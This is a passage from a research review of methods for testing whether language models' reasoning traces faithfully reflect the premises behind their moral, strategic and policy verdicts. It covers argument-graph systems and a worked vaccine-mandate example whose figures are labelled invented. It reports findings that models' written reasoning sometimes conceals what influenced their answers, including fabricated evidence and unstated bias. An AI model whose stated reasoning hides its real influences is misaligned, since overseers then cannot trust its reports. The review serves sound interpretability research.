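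Both results show that the type of moral theory in a trace poorly predicts the verdict. The reasoning may still have affected the verdict, because two utilitarian arguments can reach opposite conclusions from different estimates of the consequences.

Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, studied how models move between moral theories. They asked models to reason in four steps: identify the moral issue, consider intentions and context, evaluate the situation from several perspectives, and reach a judgment. For each step, another language model divided 100 points among five theories, including utilitarianism, Kant's ethics of duty and Aristotle's ethics of character.

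Across 1,200 scenarios, the leading theory changed from one step to the next 55% to 58% of the time in the three models analysed. Only 16% to 18% of traces kept the same leading theory throughout. The switches may be minor, because a small difference in scoring could change which theory led. The leading theory typically received about 35 points, when an equal split would have given it 20. But the switches were not random, since a leading theory picked at random at each step would stay the same throughout in fewer than 1% of traces.

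In one experiment, Huang and colleagues had six OpenAI models judge 100 scenarios with or without the four steps, either choosing their theories freely or using only one. The models' answers matched the benchmark's labels 60.8% of the time when they used the four steps and chose freely, and 53% to 54% of the time in the other three conditions. The single-theory results average over all five theories, so a poor match between some theories and some scenarios could have lowered the score even if using one well-chosen theory does no harm. The instructions also change the whole trace, so the experiment can't show which step mattered.

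The researchers also tried to change the reasoning of two open models by altering their internal activity. They first trained probes, small classifiers that read this activity, to predict the mix of theories at each step. The probes' predictions were 17% to 22% closer to the labels, measured by KL divergence, than those of a baseline that used only the step's position. The researchers then computed the average difference in internal activity between traces that kept one theory and traces that switched, and added it to the models' activity as they wrote, a technique called activation steering.

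Before steering, traces that kept one theory were slightly more accurate than traces that switched. After steering, this gap grew from 2.8 to 4.0 percentage points in Qwen2.5-72B and fell from 1.3 to −0.2 in Llama-3.3-70B. These changes are small, and the researchers steered compressed versions of the models but used uncompressed ones for the unsteered comparison. They accept that the result does not show that steering improves reasoning.

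In a further test, the researchers tried to persuade the two models to change their judgments. The models did so in 88% of attempts on traces where they had switched theories, and in 68% of attempts on the others. The test covered only 40 traces, each challenged in three ways. The researchers also selected traces by how much the models switched theories instead of making them switch, so dilemmas with strong reasons on both sides could have caused both the switching and the changed judgments.

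*Principled Under Pressure* (2026) comes closer to testing the effect of a stated principle. It compares models that reason about the stakes before acting with models that receive filler text instead. Reasoning lowered the probability of a rule-breaking choice by 35 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B and by about 8 points in OLMo-3, whose reasoning usually hit a length limit before it finished. In OLMo-3, merely naming the moral norm at stake produced about a third of the reduction (uncertainty range 18% to 64%). Stating a general rule can therefore affect a model's choice, but most of the reduction seems to have come from the rest of the reasoning.

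### Changing the case instead of the reasoning

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, edited the dilemmas themselves. In one, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. Different versions changed the hostages to "your family", described their suffering vividly, or spelled out the benefit of breaking the rule. The researchers tested 22 models with any separate reasoning mode switched off, so the study shows how these edits affect the answers but not whether any written reasoning step does. A smaller check with reasoning switched on gave nearly the same results.

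Most of the edits made models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule. Models that rarely broke rules in the original dilemmas shifted about as much as the others. On average, explicitly stating the benefits had the largest effect on models, while a personal relationship had the largest effect on the 132 people in a small survey. Models that agreed with people about the original dilemmas did not necessarily respond to the edits in the same way.

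This method can help identify an unstated warrant. A model that followed the rule "never kill, whatever the consequences" should give the same answer whoever the hostages are. If its answer changes when the hostages are family, it may be applying a rule with an exception for relatives. Spelling out a benefit, by contrast, often emphasizes a reason the reader could already see. If that changed the answer a lot, it would mean that wording can influence an answer without adding much support.

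Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge that they did not test morally irrelevant edits, so some of the shift could come from the extra text. They also steered one 8-billion-parameter model using the difference in its internal activity between original and edited dilemmas. On 32 new scenarios, adding this difference increased the model's response to the edits, and subtracting it reduced or reversed the response. Steering changes how strongly the model reacts to context without changing any stated reason.

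### Strategy, forecasting and policy

No published study appears to have edited individual steps in a model's reasoning about policy. The closest experiments concern games, forecasts, and legal and academic judgments with a fixed set of answers.

*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) inserted a flawed argument at the start of 12 open models' reasoning traces. Its 7,186 items include 1,082 multiple-choice legal questions and 1,075 decisions on whether to accept a research paper. A model counted as faithful if its reasoning and answer were consistent, both with and without the flawed argument, and if the argument changed the position taken in the reasoning or the answer. About half of all results failed this test. Failures were less common in law and paper review than in mathematics and code.

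That difference does not necessarily mean that traces on questions of judgment are more trustworthy. Under this definition, a model that spots the flaw, explains it and keeps its original position counts as unfaithful, because the argument had no effect. Mistakes may be easier to spot in mathematics than in law, but that could explain only part of the difference, since Han and colleagues attribute most failures to inconsistency between the reasoning and the answer.

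In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had three models play four-in-a-row, a board game in which players try to line up four pieces. They sorted the paragraphs of each reasoning trace by the move discussed. They then removed the concluding paragraphs, along with some or all of the discussion of one possible move, and asked the model to choose again. The table shows how often each model changed its move.

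| What remained of the discussion | Discussion of the chosen move | Discussion of a rejected move |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
| The move and its immediate consequences | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% | 2.1%, 0.0%, 1.7% |
| The above and the analysis of later moves | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% | 1.7%, 0.0%, 1.7% |

The models clearly depended on the discussion of the move they chose. Chen and colleagues conclude that looking further ahead had almost no effect, but the removals alone do not establish this. A paragraph may call a move strong because of analysis the model wrote earlier, so removing only the earlier text leaves the influence of that analysis in place. A separate comparison of two formulas for predicting the model's choices does support the conclusion. In 1,236 turns, the formula that ignored later moves was right and the one that used them was wrong, while the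 reverse happened in 512.

In the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) studied a 14-billion-parameter model in 250 games against five kinds of opponent. After each sentence of a reasoning trace, they asked the model what kind of opponent it faced and what it would do. The model's view of its opponent generally settled before its choice of action. Against an opponent that always cooperated, its view settled 40% of the way through the trace on average, and its choice of action settled near the end.

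We would expect this order if the belief about the opponent were a premise for the action, but it doesn't prove that the belief caused the action. Tirapongprasert and colleagues also deleted sentences and measured the effect on later ones, but they did not reverse the belief to see whether the action changed. The right belief also wasn't always necessary. Against an opponent that played at random, the model identified the opponent only 26% of the time but gave the best action, defection, an average probability of 87%. Defection is also the best choice against several other opponents, so a wrong belief could still lead to the right action.

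Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, removed news articles from the prompts of an 8-billion-parameter model trained to predict events. In 23% of the cases where this had a large effect on the forecast, the written reasoning did not change to match. When they inserted fabricated evidence, the written reasoning concealed the influence of that evidence only 2.9% of the time.

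Sarfati and colleagues also made a larger model from the same family answer before reasoning. These early answers mostly matched the forecasts and confidence it gave after reasoning, and reasoning improved accuracy only slightly. In such a model, editing a premise in the trace might not change the forecast, even if the model had based the forecast on the same fact in a news article.

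## Asking the model for an argument graph and computing the answer from it

Testing a reasoning trace requires finding the arguments in it and then running experiments to learn whether the answer depended on them. A developer can avoid both steps by asking the model to state its arguments separately, as a graph, and using a fixed rule to compute the answer from them. The model writes each premise in reply to a request for one argument for or against a particular statement, so the developer already knows what the premise supports. The developer can also calculate how much the answer depends on that premise.

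### Dung's framework of arguments and attacks

Rules of this kind go back to the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung. In *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, Dung (1995) ignored the internal structure of arguments and considered only which arguments attack which. He defined an argumentation framework as a set of arguments and a list of attacks between them.

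In Dung's example, two people whose countries are at war dispute who is blocking negotiations. One says the other's government is to blame because it doesn't recognise the speaker's government (argument P). The other replies that neither government recognises the other (Q). The first speaker answers that the other government is a terrorist government (R). P and Q attack each other because each blames the other side. R attacks Q because it offers a reason for the first speaker's government to refuse recognition, and nothing attacks R.

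An argument is acceptable with respect to a set of arguments if the set attacks everything that attacks it. The most cautious way to decide what to accept is to start with an empty set and keep adding whatever is acceptable:

1. R goes in, because nothing attacks it.
2. P goes in, because its only attacker is Q, and R attacks Q.
3. Q stays out, because nothing in the set attacks R.

The result, P and R, is called the grounded extension. In the care-home trace, "Staff may refuse treatment" attacks the recommendation, and "they can work elsewhere" attacks that objection. The same procedure accepts the recommendation, but would reject it without that reply.

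The procedure is less useful when two arguments attack each other and no other argument attacks either one. For example, one argument is that Richard Nixon was a pacifist because he was a Quaker, and another is that he was not because he was a Republican. The grounded extension is empty in this case. Dung's theory also identifies each argument as a position that someone could defend, but it gives no basis for choosing between them. Many open questions are like this, with reasons on both sides that don't refute each other.

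### Adding support and strength

A quantitative bipolar argumentation framework adds a second kind of link, support, and gives every argument a base score between 0 and 1 for its strength considered alone. A rule then combines the scores. The most common one in work with language models is DF-QuAD, short for "discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate". It starts with the arguments that nothing supports or attacks and works up to the main claim. For each argument, it first combines the strengths *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on of the supporters:

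*S* = 1 − (1 − *s*₁)(1 − *s*₂)…

It combines the attackers into *A* in the same way. If there are no supporters or no attackers, the corresponding total is 0. An argument with base score *b* then has the strength

*b* + (1 − *b*)(*S* − *A*) if *S* is at least *A*

*b* − *b*(*A* − *S*) if *A* is larger

Suppose "The city should adopt the mandate" starts at 0.5. "A mandate would save lives" supports it with a strength of 0.8, and "Staff may refuse treatment" attacks it with a strength of 0.4. The claim ends at

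0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.7

Without the support, it ends at

0.5 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3

If the system recommends whatever scores above 0.5, deleting that one support reverses the recommendation.

The rule treats all supporters as convergent. If "Fewer staff would be off sick" also supported the claim, with a strength of 0.5, the combined support would be 0.9 and the claim would end at 0.75. The rule doesn't work for linked premises. For example, "Residents often die of flu" and "Vaccinated staff pass on less flu" could be entered as separate supporters of the claim that a mandate would save lives. Deleting one would then leave the other's support in place, although neither supports the claim much on its own. They have to be entered as a single argument, which means a user can't delete one without the other.

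### Argumentative LLMs

*Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that uses this rule to judge whether claims are true. The system prompts a model separately for a short argument supporting the claim and one attacking it. The model can decline to give an argument if there is no convincing one. In a deeper version, the model also writes a supporter and an attacker for each of those two arguments, which makes seven statements including the claim. The model then rates each argument from 0% to 100%, and these ratings are the arguments' base scores. The claim's base score is either a neutral 0.5 or the model's confidence that the claim is true. The system answers "true" if the claim's final score under DF-QuAD is above 0.5.

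Freedman and colleagues tested the system on three sets of 500 claims, half of them true. The table shows the share of correct answers for two OpenAI models, with one argument for and one against each claim.

| Model and claims | Direct question | Chain of thought | Confidence alone | Graph, neutral start | Graph, start at model's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, common misconceptions | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
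| GPT-4o mini, multi-step general knowledge | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o mini, medicine | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o, medicine | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.83 |

Freedman and colleagues conclude that the system performs about as well as chain-of-thought prompting. That is fair for the version that starts from the model's confidence, but in these tests the arguments made that version only zero to two percentage points more accurate than the confidence alone. When the claim started at 0.5, so that the answer depended only on the arguments, accuracy was 4 to 12 points lower than when the researchers asked the model directly.

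One of the paper's examples shows how much the starting score can contribute. The model Mixtral answered no when asked whether Kepler's works were once banned in Spain, both directly and after reasoning step by step. In the graph, the claim had a supporting argument scored 0.85 and an attacking argument scored 0.70, and its final score was 0.75, which counts as true. DF-QuAD gives 0.75 only if the claim started at about 0.71. With a neutral starting score, the result would have been about 0.58.

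The gap remains with a newer model. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 2,186 yes-or-no questions about real debates, such as which side won or whether a reply changed someone's mind. The model got 74.4% right when asked directly. Freedman and colleagues' method with a neutral start got 65.7% right, or 64.6% with the deeper graph.

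Han and colleagues' own version reached 78.4%. It generates arguments from each debater's perspective and takes its starting score from a separate model that specialises in choosing between fixed options. That model was right 77.0% of the time without the graph. With a neutral starting score, their version scored 74.8%, about the same as asking DeepSeek directly. The graph helped most when the starting score was close to 0.5. When the separate model was at least 80% confident, the graph corrected 25 of its errors but introduced 33 new ones.

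The fixed rule does not seem to be the weak point. When Han and colleagues gave a language model the same graph, scores and starting value and asked it for a verdict, it was right 75.1% of the time, compared with 78.4% for the calculation. Scoring arguments by comparing them in pairs may help. *ART* describes a related method in which a judge model does this, and reports significantly better results than direct or chain-of-thought prompting.

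### Contesting a premise

Besides accuracy, Freedman and colleagues wanted users to be able to correct the system's reasoning and know what effect a correction would have. In one of their cases, the system wrongly judged a claim false because of an attacking argument scored at 0.9. The argument contained a fallacy, and lowering its score to 0.5 changed the verdict to true.

They also proved that under DF-QuAD, raising the score of an argument on the claim's side can't lower the claim's strength, and raising the score of an opposing argument can't increase it. The same holds for adding arguments. (An attack on an attacker counts as being on the claim's side.) A correction may still have no effect. If one attacker already has a strength of 1, the combined attack is 1 whatever the others score, so lowering another attacker's score changes nothing. A different rule, the quadratic energy model,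 satisfies a stricter version of these guarantees but was slightly less accurate in their tests.

In the care-home graph, a council member could attack "A mandate would save lives" with the undercutter "Nobody has checked whether any staff are still unvaccinated". If the undercutter scores 0.6, the support falls from 0.8 to 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.32. The claim's final score is then 0.5 − 0.5 × (0.4 − 0.32) = 0.46, and the system no longer recommends the mandate. Nobody could calculate in advance how adding the same sentence to a reasoning trace would change the model's answer.

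*ARGORA* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) automates this kind of check. Several copies of a model argue in the role of experts, and a program deletes each link in turn and recalculates the claim's strength. An argument's effect is the claim's strength with the link minus its strength without it. In the care-home graph, before the council member's attack is added, the effect is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 for the support and 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 for the original attack.

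Jin and colleagues state that these explanations are internal to the graph and don't show whether the decision is right. So the model that coordinates the discussion and assigns the base scores judges the main arguments again, without seeing the scores or the graph. If it disagrees strongly enough with the calculated result, the program can delete a link to make the calculation match the model's verdict. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that this may undermine the structure that makes the system interpretable. With DF-QuAD, the override changed accuracy by at most half a percentage point on any of seven benchmarks, which doesn't seem worth the risk to interpretability.

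*Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (2026) also points out that a user's correction applies only to the case in which it is made. A council member who corrects the graph for one city will have to make the same correction again for the next.

### Where the scores come from

A single rating in Freedman and colleagues' system covers both whether an argument is true and how well it supports or attacks its target. If "Fewer staff would be off sick" gets 0.4, a user can't tell whether the low score reflects the argument's truth or its relevance. Han and colleagues ask the model for the two ratings separately and multiply them, so a premise rated 0.9 for truth and 0.4 for relevance contributes 0.36. An undercutter should then lower only the relevance rating. Merging the two ratings reduced their method's accuracy from 78.4% to 76.7%.

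*Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models* (Zhou, Dejl and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways of producing the ratings. One was to ask the model directly, and the other three generated several versions of an argument and measured how consistent they were. Asking directly was the best method, or statistically indistinguishable from the best, in all 36 combinations of model, dataset and settings. In one combination it gave an accuracy of 0.656, while the other methods gave between 0.464 and 0.526, which is roughly chance. The models were small and each test ran only once, but the verdict depended heavily on the rating method, so poor ratings make it unreliable.

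Putting the scores in a graph also does little to make a model's beliefs more coherent. *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs* (Freedman and Toni, 2025) used GPT-4o to generate claims whose truth is uncertain, such as that left-handed people have a slightly higher average IQ, along with each claim's negation, a more specific version and a more general one. The researchers checked the results by hand. The probabilities of a claim and its negation should add up to 1, and a more specific claim should be less probable than the original. The table gives averages over seven models.

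| | Direct question | Chain of thought | Argument graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific version rated less probable | 58.4% | 57.6% | 58.2% |
| General version rated more probable | 71.8% | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Claim and negation miss 1 by more than 0.15 | 64.0% | 64.6% | 59.9% |

The results differ greatly between models, which the averages don't show. For Llama 3, the graph reduced the rate of misses larger than 0.15 from 90.5% to 61.5%, while for Gemma it increased the rate from 50.2% to 74.8%. The comparison puts the graph at a slight disadvantage, because the other two methods averaged five answers and the graph used one. But there is no reason to expect the graph to improve the results much, because DF-QuAD makes scores consistent only within one graph, and the model builds separate graphs for a claim and its negation, with new arguments and ratings.

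### GroundWork: people and a model edit one structure

A number between 0 and 1 is a crude summary of why a premise matters. In *GroundWork* (2026), Vink, Kim and colleagues describe a system that keeps Toulmin's distinctions and leaves people to weigh the premises. A language model extracts claims, grounds (Toulmin's data), warrants, backing, qualifiers and rebuttals from a set of documents. This record stays fixed during the analysis, and the user builds an argument from it in a separate workspace.

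The user can add, relabel, connect or delete parts, mark them as confirmed or questioned, and set evidence aside to see what remains. The model can find evidence or propose a missing warrant, but its proposals enter the argument only if the user accepts them. GroundWork therefore combines mined and elicited structure. It has no equivalent of DF-QuAD. A count of supporting and opposing items updates after each edit, but a language model rewrites the overall judgment, so the user can't calculate in advance how an edit will affect that judgment.

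Vink and colleagues wrote three scenarios to demonstrate GroundWork. In one, a medical researcher assesses the claim that a redesigned cancer drug improves outcomes for patients. The system finds 16 items in favour and four against, but sorting them by source shows that 12 of the 16 come from studies in mice. In the clinical trial, the response rate was 27.7% with the drug and 36.0% without it. The argument depends on a warrant that results in mice carry over to patients, which none of the papers states. GroundWork marks this warrant as inferred, and the researcher narrows the claim to mice. The example shows why a bare count of reasons can mislead, though Vink and colleagues chose it to suit the system.

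The researchers also showed GroundWork to four professionals from their own networks: a consultancy analyst, a business executive, an attorney and an immunologist. Each session lasted about an hour and combined an interview with a guided demonstration. All four recognised the parts of an argument from their own work, but they put those parts together in different ways. The attorney usually starts with a claim and looks for relevant law, while the analyst gathers pieces of information until they form an overall picture.

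The participants also distinguished the role of a piece of evidence in an argument from the weight it should get. For the attorney, a supreme court decision outweighs any number of lower-court decisions, and the immunologist gives little weight to papers that haven't been peer-reviewed. DF-QuAD can't easily express the attorney's rule, because enough weak supporters will outweigh a strong attacker unless the attacker's strength is exactly 1. The analyst thought people come to understand documents by working through them, and worried that a ready-made structure would take over part of that process.

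The study provides some evidence that experts find Toulmin's parts natural to work with. It didn't measure whether they reached better conclusions or noticed more errors, or include a comparison with an ordinary chat interface. Vink and colleagues describe the study as small and formative.

### What the graph explains

Freedman and colleagues call their graphs faithful explanations because a known rule computes the verdict from the arguments and their scores. This makes the graphs faithful to the system as a whole, a guarantee reasoning traces lack, but not to the language model inside it. Accuracy on medical claims was 85% when GPT-4o was asked directly and 74% when the graph decided from a neutral start, so the two methods must have disagreed on at least 11% of the claims. For those claims, the graph can't explain how the model reaches the answer it gives when asked directly.

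The prompts also determine the form of the graph. If they request one argument on each side, a claim with ten good reasons and one weak objection looks evenly disputed. A diagram mined from a trace can misrepresent it, but readers can check the diagram against the trace, whereas an elicited graph has no source text to check. It may also include arguments that the model would not have produced without being asked for them.

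None of this has to matter to a council that wants a recommendation it can examine and correct, since it can adopt the graph's answer and ignore what the model would have said. Doing so probably loses some accuracy, at least with a neutral start. How much is unknown for questions like the mandate, because all these accuracy figures come from questions with a recorded answer. But a neutral start keeps the verdict dependent on the stated arguments. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026) fixes the claim's starting score at 0.5 for every question and adds "uncertain" as a third verdict, which would suit many open questions.

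Even with a neutral start, the model's unstated opinion can affect the answer through the ratings. The model may rate "A mandate would save lives" 0.8 and "Staff may refuse treatment" 0.4 because it already favours the mandate, and its preference would then look like the result of weighing arguments. Researchers could test for this by adapting Macar and colleagues' experiment with a professor's hint. They would keep the wording of the arguments fixed, tell the model in half of the runs that a professor supports the mandate, and ask it to rate the arguments again. If the ratings moved towards the professor's view, the answer computed from the graph would reflect a bias that appears in none of its arguments.

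## Testing the premises of one recommendation step by step

The care-home trace is short enough to test in full. A researcher would divide it into units, draw its argument graph, predict which edits should change the recommendation, make those edits, and compare the results with the predictions. Nobody has run this experiment, so every approval rate given for the trace (the share of runs in which the model recommends the mandate) is invented for illustration.

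1. Care-home residents often die of flu.
2. Vaccinated staff pass on less flu.
3. So a mandate would save lives.
4. Fewer staff would be off sick.
5. Staff may refuse treatment, but they can work elsewhere.
6. The city should adopt the mandate.

The researcher starts by deleting sentence 6 from every version and letting the model finish the trace itself. Otherwise the model could copy its recommendation from the text, which is a weakness of some published deletion tests. Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, deleted single steps from correct mathematics traces by four reasoning models, and only 205 of 11,549 deletions led to a wrong answer. But the rest of each trace stayed in place, and the end of a trace usually contains the answer. For one model, QwQ-32B, the last 5% of the steps was always enough to recover the answer.

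### Finding units that recur

The program in *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* can produce different diagrams of the same text, so the researcher runs a program ten times to divide the trace into units and diagram them, then keeps the units that appear in at least eight runs.

| Unit | Runs that contain it (invented) |
|---|---|
| Care-home residents often die of flu | 9 |
| Vaccinated staff pass on less flu | 9 |
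| So a mandate would save lives | 10 |
| Fewer staff would be off sick | 10 |
| Staff may refuse treatment | 6 |
| But they can work elsewhere | 6 |
| Staff may refuse treatment, but they can work elsewhere | 4 |

One run merged the first two sentences, and four left the sentence about refusal whole instead of splitting it. Neither version of that sentence appears in eight or more runs, so the researcher keeps both for later. Someone should also read the list, because a program can make the same mistake in all ten runs.

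A fixed rule would give the same units every time, but they might be useless for this purpose. Zhai and colleagues cut traces at blank lines and before sentences that open with words such as "So" or "Wait", then join any piece shorter than 12 words to the one before it. Their rule would put the first two sentences of the care-home trace in one unit and everything from "So a mandate would save lives" onwards in another. The second unit would contain a conclusion, another benefit, an objection, a reply and the recommendation.

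Zhai and colleagues also tried minimum lengths of 6, 18 and 24 words, and their estimate of how much of a trace was redundant stayed between 75.7% and 76.3%. None of those settings would change how the rule divides the care-home trace. The choice of units can have little effect on an average over hundreds of traces even though a test of one premise depends on it.

The ten diagrams also differ in one link. Suppose seven attach "Fewer staff would be off sick" directly to the recommendation, and three attach it to "a mandate would save lives". The researcher keeps both versions of the graph because they predict different results.

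### Predictions from the graph

Sentences 1 to 3 give saving lives as a reason for the mandate, and sentence 4 gives lower sick leave. If these are separate benefits, either could support the recommendation alone. If lower sick leave matters only because it saves lives, removing the claim that the mandate saves lives should remove most of the support.

For the graph with separate benefits, DF-QuAD gives a more detailed prediction. With strengths of 0.8 for saving lives, 0.5 for sick leave and 0.4 for the objection, the recommendation scores 0.75. It scores 0.55 without the lives reason, 0.70 without the sick-leave reason and 0.30 without either. These scores are not approval rates, so only their pattern can be compared with approval rates. Removing each reason alone lowers the score by 0.20 and 0.05, a total of 0.25, but removing both together lowers it by 0.45.

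The researcher writes these predictions down before running any tests, so that nobody can pick the graph afterwards to fit the results. The predictions all assume that the model relies on the argument it wrote.

### Removing reasons singly and together

The researcher runs each version of the trace 100 times.

| Version of the trace | Approval rate (invented) |
|---|---|
| Both reasons present | 0.80 |
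| Lives reason removed | 0.74 |
| Sick-leave reason removed | 0.78 |
| Both reasons removed | 0.35 |

Removing both reasons lowers the rate by 0.45. Removing one at a time lowers it by only 0.06 and 0.02, drops that chance could easily produce in samples of this size, so a researcher who stopped there would report that neither reason mattered. The small drop after removing the lives reason alone also favours the graph with separate benefits.

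Philosophers of causation call this pattern overdetermination. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) gives the example of two simultaneous fatal shots. Under the "but-for" test, an event is a cause only if the outcome would not have happened without it. Either shot alone would have killed the victim, so the test wrongly implies that neither shot caused the death.

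A single number can summarise the four rates. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026), a study of the information that robot-control models use, measures how far the joint effect of two pieces of information differs from the sum of their separate effects:

interaction = rate with both − rate with only A − rate with only B + rate with neither

For the two benefits, this gives 0.80 − 0.78 − 0.74 + 0.35 = −0.37. A negative value suggests that the reasons can replace each other, a positive one suggests that they depend on each other, and 0 means that their effects are additive. With 100 runs of each version, the interaction's 95% margin of error is about 0.17, so it is clearly below zero, even though the drop for either benefit alone is not distinguishable from chance.

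A negative interaction does not prove that the model treats each benefit as sufficient. The model might add up its reasons and approve whenever the total passes a threshold. If one benefit is usually enough to pass it, the approval rates would show the same negative interaction.

In mathematics traces, a model can also do without most steps individually but still need some of them when deletions accumulate. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, changing one step rarely mattered. The researchers also deleted steps cumulatively, after removing any that gave away the answer. They kept a deletion only if the model still answered correctly in at least four of five attempts and the remaining text stayed reasonably probable. On average, their best method reduced the part of the trace needed for the answer to between 18% and 31% of its steps, depending on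 the model and the problems.

### Testing linked premises

"Care-home residents often die of flu" and "Vaccinated staff pass on less flu" are linked, so removing either should remove most of the support they provide together. That loss would not lower the rate much in the full trace, where removing the entire lives reason lowered it only to 0.74 because the sick-leave reason remained. Removing half of the lives reason would probably not lower it further.

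The researcher therefore leaves the sick-leave sentence out of every version of this test, along with "So a mandate would save lives," which would give the model the conclusion without either premise. Suppose the model draws that conclusion itself when both premises are present, so the approval rate stays at 0.78.

| Premises left in the trace | Approval rate (invented) |
|---|---|
| Both | 0.78 |
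| Only "Care-home residents often die of flu" | 0.38 |
| Only "Vaccinated staff pass on less flu" | 0.41 |
| Neither | 0.35 |

Removing one premise lowers the rate by 0.37 or 0.40, depending on which is removed, and removing both lowers it by 0.43. The interaction is 0.78 − 0.38 − 0.41 + 0.35 = 0.34, with a margin of about 0.18. The interaction between the two benefits has the opposite sign.

According to ICAR's *Linked Argumentation*, Walton similarly held that an opponent can refute a linked argument by showing that one premise is false, but has to test each convergent argument separately. Some philosophers have tried to turn this distinction into a definition. *The TRUE Test of Linkage* (1994) proposes the "Type Reduction Upon Elimination" test, which checks whether eliminating a premise reduces the type of support that the others give. *The Linked-Convergent Distinction* (2014) considers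 the search for any such criterion futile but the distinction still useful.

Yu and Zenker (2022), in *Identifying Linked and Convergent Argument Structures*, object that these tests are circular. Analysts are supposed to identify an argument's structure before they judge its strength, but the tests require them to judge how strong the argument would be without a premise. The experiment on the model avoids this circularity because the researcher counts recommendations instead of judging strength. But the counts show how the premises combine for this model, which may differ from how they support the conclusion in the text. A model that reasons poorly might recommend the mandate whenever it reads that residents die of flu, even if vaccination did nothing to stop staff from spreading it.

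### Reasons that appear only after an edit

Joint removal works for reasons already in the trace, but a model may write a new reason to replace one the researcher removed. Suppose the trace contains only the lives reason, and the researcher deletes it. The model then writes that outbreaks are expensive for the city and recommends the mandate on that ground. The approval rate hardly changes, even though the lives reason produced the original recommendation.

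Liu, Shao and Liao study this problem, called preemption, in Dung's argument graphs (*Beyond But-for Test*, 2026). In their example, one argument defends a conclusion and also blocks a second route by which another argument could defend it. If an analyst rejects the first argument, the second route opens and the conclusion is still accepted. To solve this, Liu and colleagues reject the first argument but keep the blocked part of the second route at its original status. The conclusion is then no longer accepted, which identifies the first argument as a cause.

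For the care-home trace, the researcher would have to remove the reason about lives and also keep out the argument about cost. The repeated resampling that Macar and colleagues used to measure resilience can do this. But it selects runs in which the model gives no replacement reason, and in those runs the model may already have been leaning against the mandate, which would make the measured drop too large. The researcher can check for this by applying the same selection to runs that still contain the reason about lives.

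### Three edits to the lives reason

The researcher can test a premise by deleting it, replacing it with its opposite, adding an undercutter that doesn't dispute the premise itself, or stating the warrant and then denying it. All these edits concern the reason about saving lives, so the researcher leaves the sick-leave sentence and "So a mandate would save lives" out of every version.

| Edit | Text added | Approval rate (invented) |
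|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.78 |
| Delete sentence 2 | – | 0.38 |
| Replace sentence 2 | "Vaccinated staff pass on as much flu as other staff." | 0.20 |
| Add an undercutter | "Nobody has checked whether any staff are still unvaccinated." | 0.52 |
| State the warrant | "A city should adopt a health measure that saves lives among people in care, provided that those it burdens have a reasonable way out." | 0.80 |
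| Deny the warrant | "Saving lives among people in care is not enough reason to adopt a health measure, even if those it burdens have a reasonable way out." | 0.45 |

The undercutter lowers the approval rate less than the replacement does. We would expect this from a reasoner who relied on the argument, since the undercutter only creates doubt about whether a mandate would save lives. Stating the warrant changes almost nothing, as we would expect if the model already accepts the rule. The researcher should also read some of the continuations, because the approval rate alone can't show whether the model used, disputed or ignored an added sentence.

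### Facts that stay in the model

Replacing sentence 2 lowers the approval rate further than deleting it, because after a deletion the model can still supply the fact from its training. This may also explain why the model still recommends the mandate in 35% of runs with both benefits deleted. If the question included a fact about flu, the researcher would have to edit the question as well.

Some researchers try to remove the fact from the model. In *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) had four language models answer multiple-choice questions from four datasets. They erased the information in individual reasoning steps from the models' parameters. Erasing a key step frequently changed the model's answer. The reasoning that models wrote afterwards also supported different answers.

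*Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) uses the same method and describes it in detail. The researchers train the model to assign lower probability to the content words of one step than the original model did. They penalize changes to its predictions on other steps from the same dataset. Then they ask the model the question again.

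Unlearning a premise tests something different from editing the trace. If unlearning "Vaccinated staff pass on less flu" changed the recommendation, the recommendation would depend on the model's knowledge of that fact, but the sentence in the trace might still have no effect. The training could also damage related knowledge, such as what the model knows about other vaccines. Unlearning also requires access to the model's parameters, which companies do not provide for most leading models.

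### A warrant with no text to remove

The researcher can't delete a warrant that the trace never states. They can deny it, but the denial above is also a strong hint that the city should not adopt the mandate. A model could follow that hint without ever having relied on the warrant.

The better test compares rival warrants in cases where they disagree. The researcher writes down several candidates, including two wordings of the same rule:

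- "A city should adopt a health measure that saves lives among people in care, provided that those it burdens have a reasonable way out."
- "If a measure protects the lives of people in care, and those it burdens can reasonably avoid it, the city should adopt it."
- "A city should require of care workers any treatment that saves more lives than it takes."

Only the last rule applies whether or not staff can work elsewhere. To tell the two rules apart, the researcher changes "but they can work elsewhere" to "and the city runs every care home within commuting distance".

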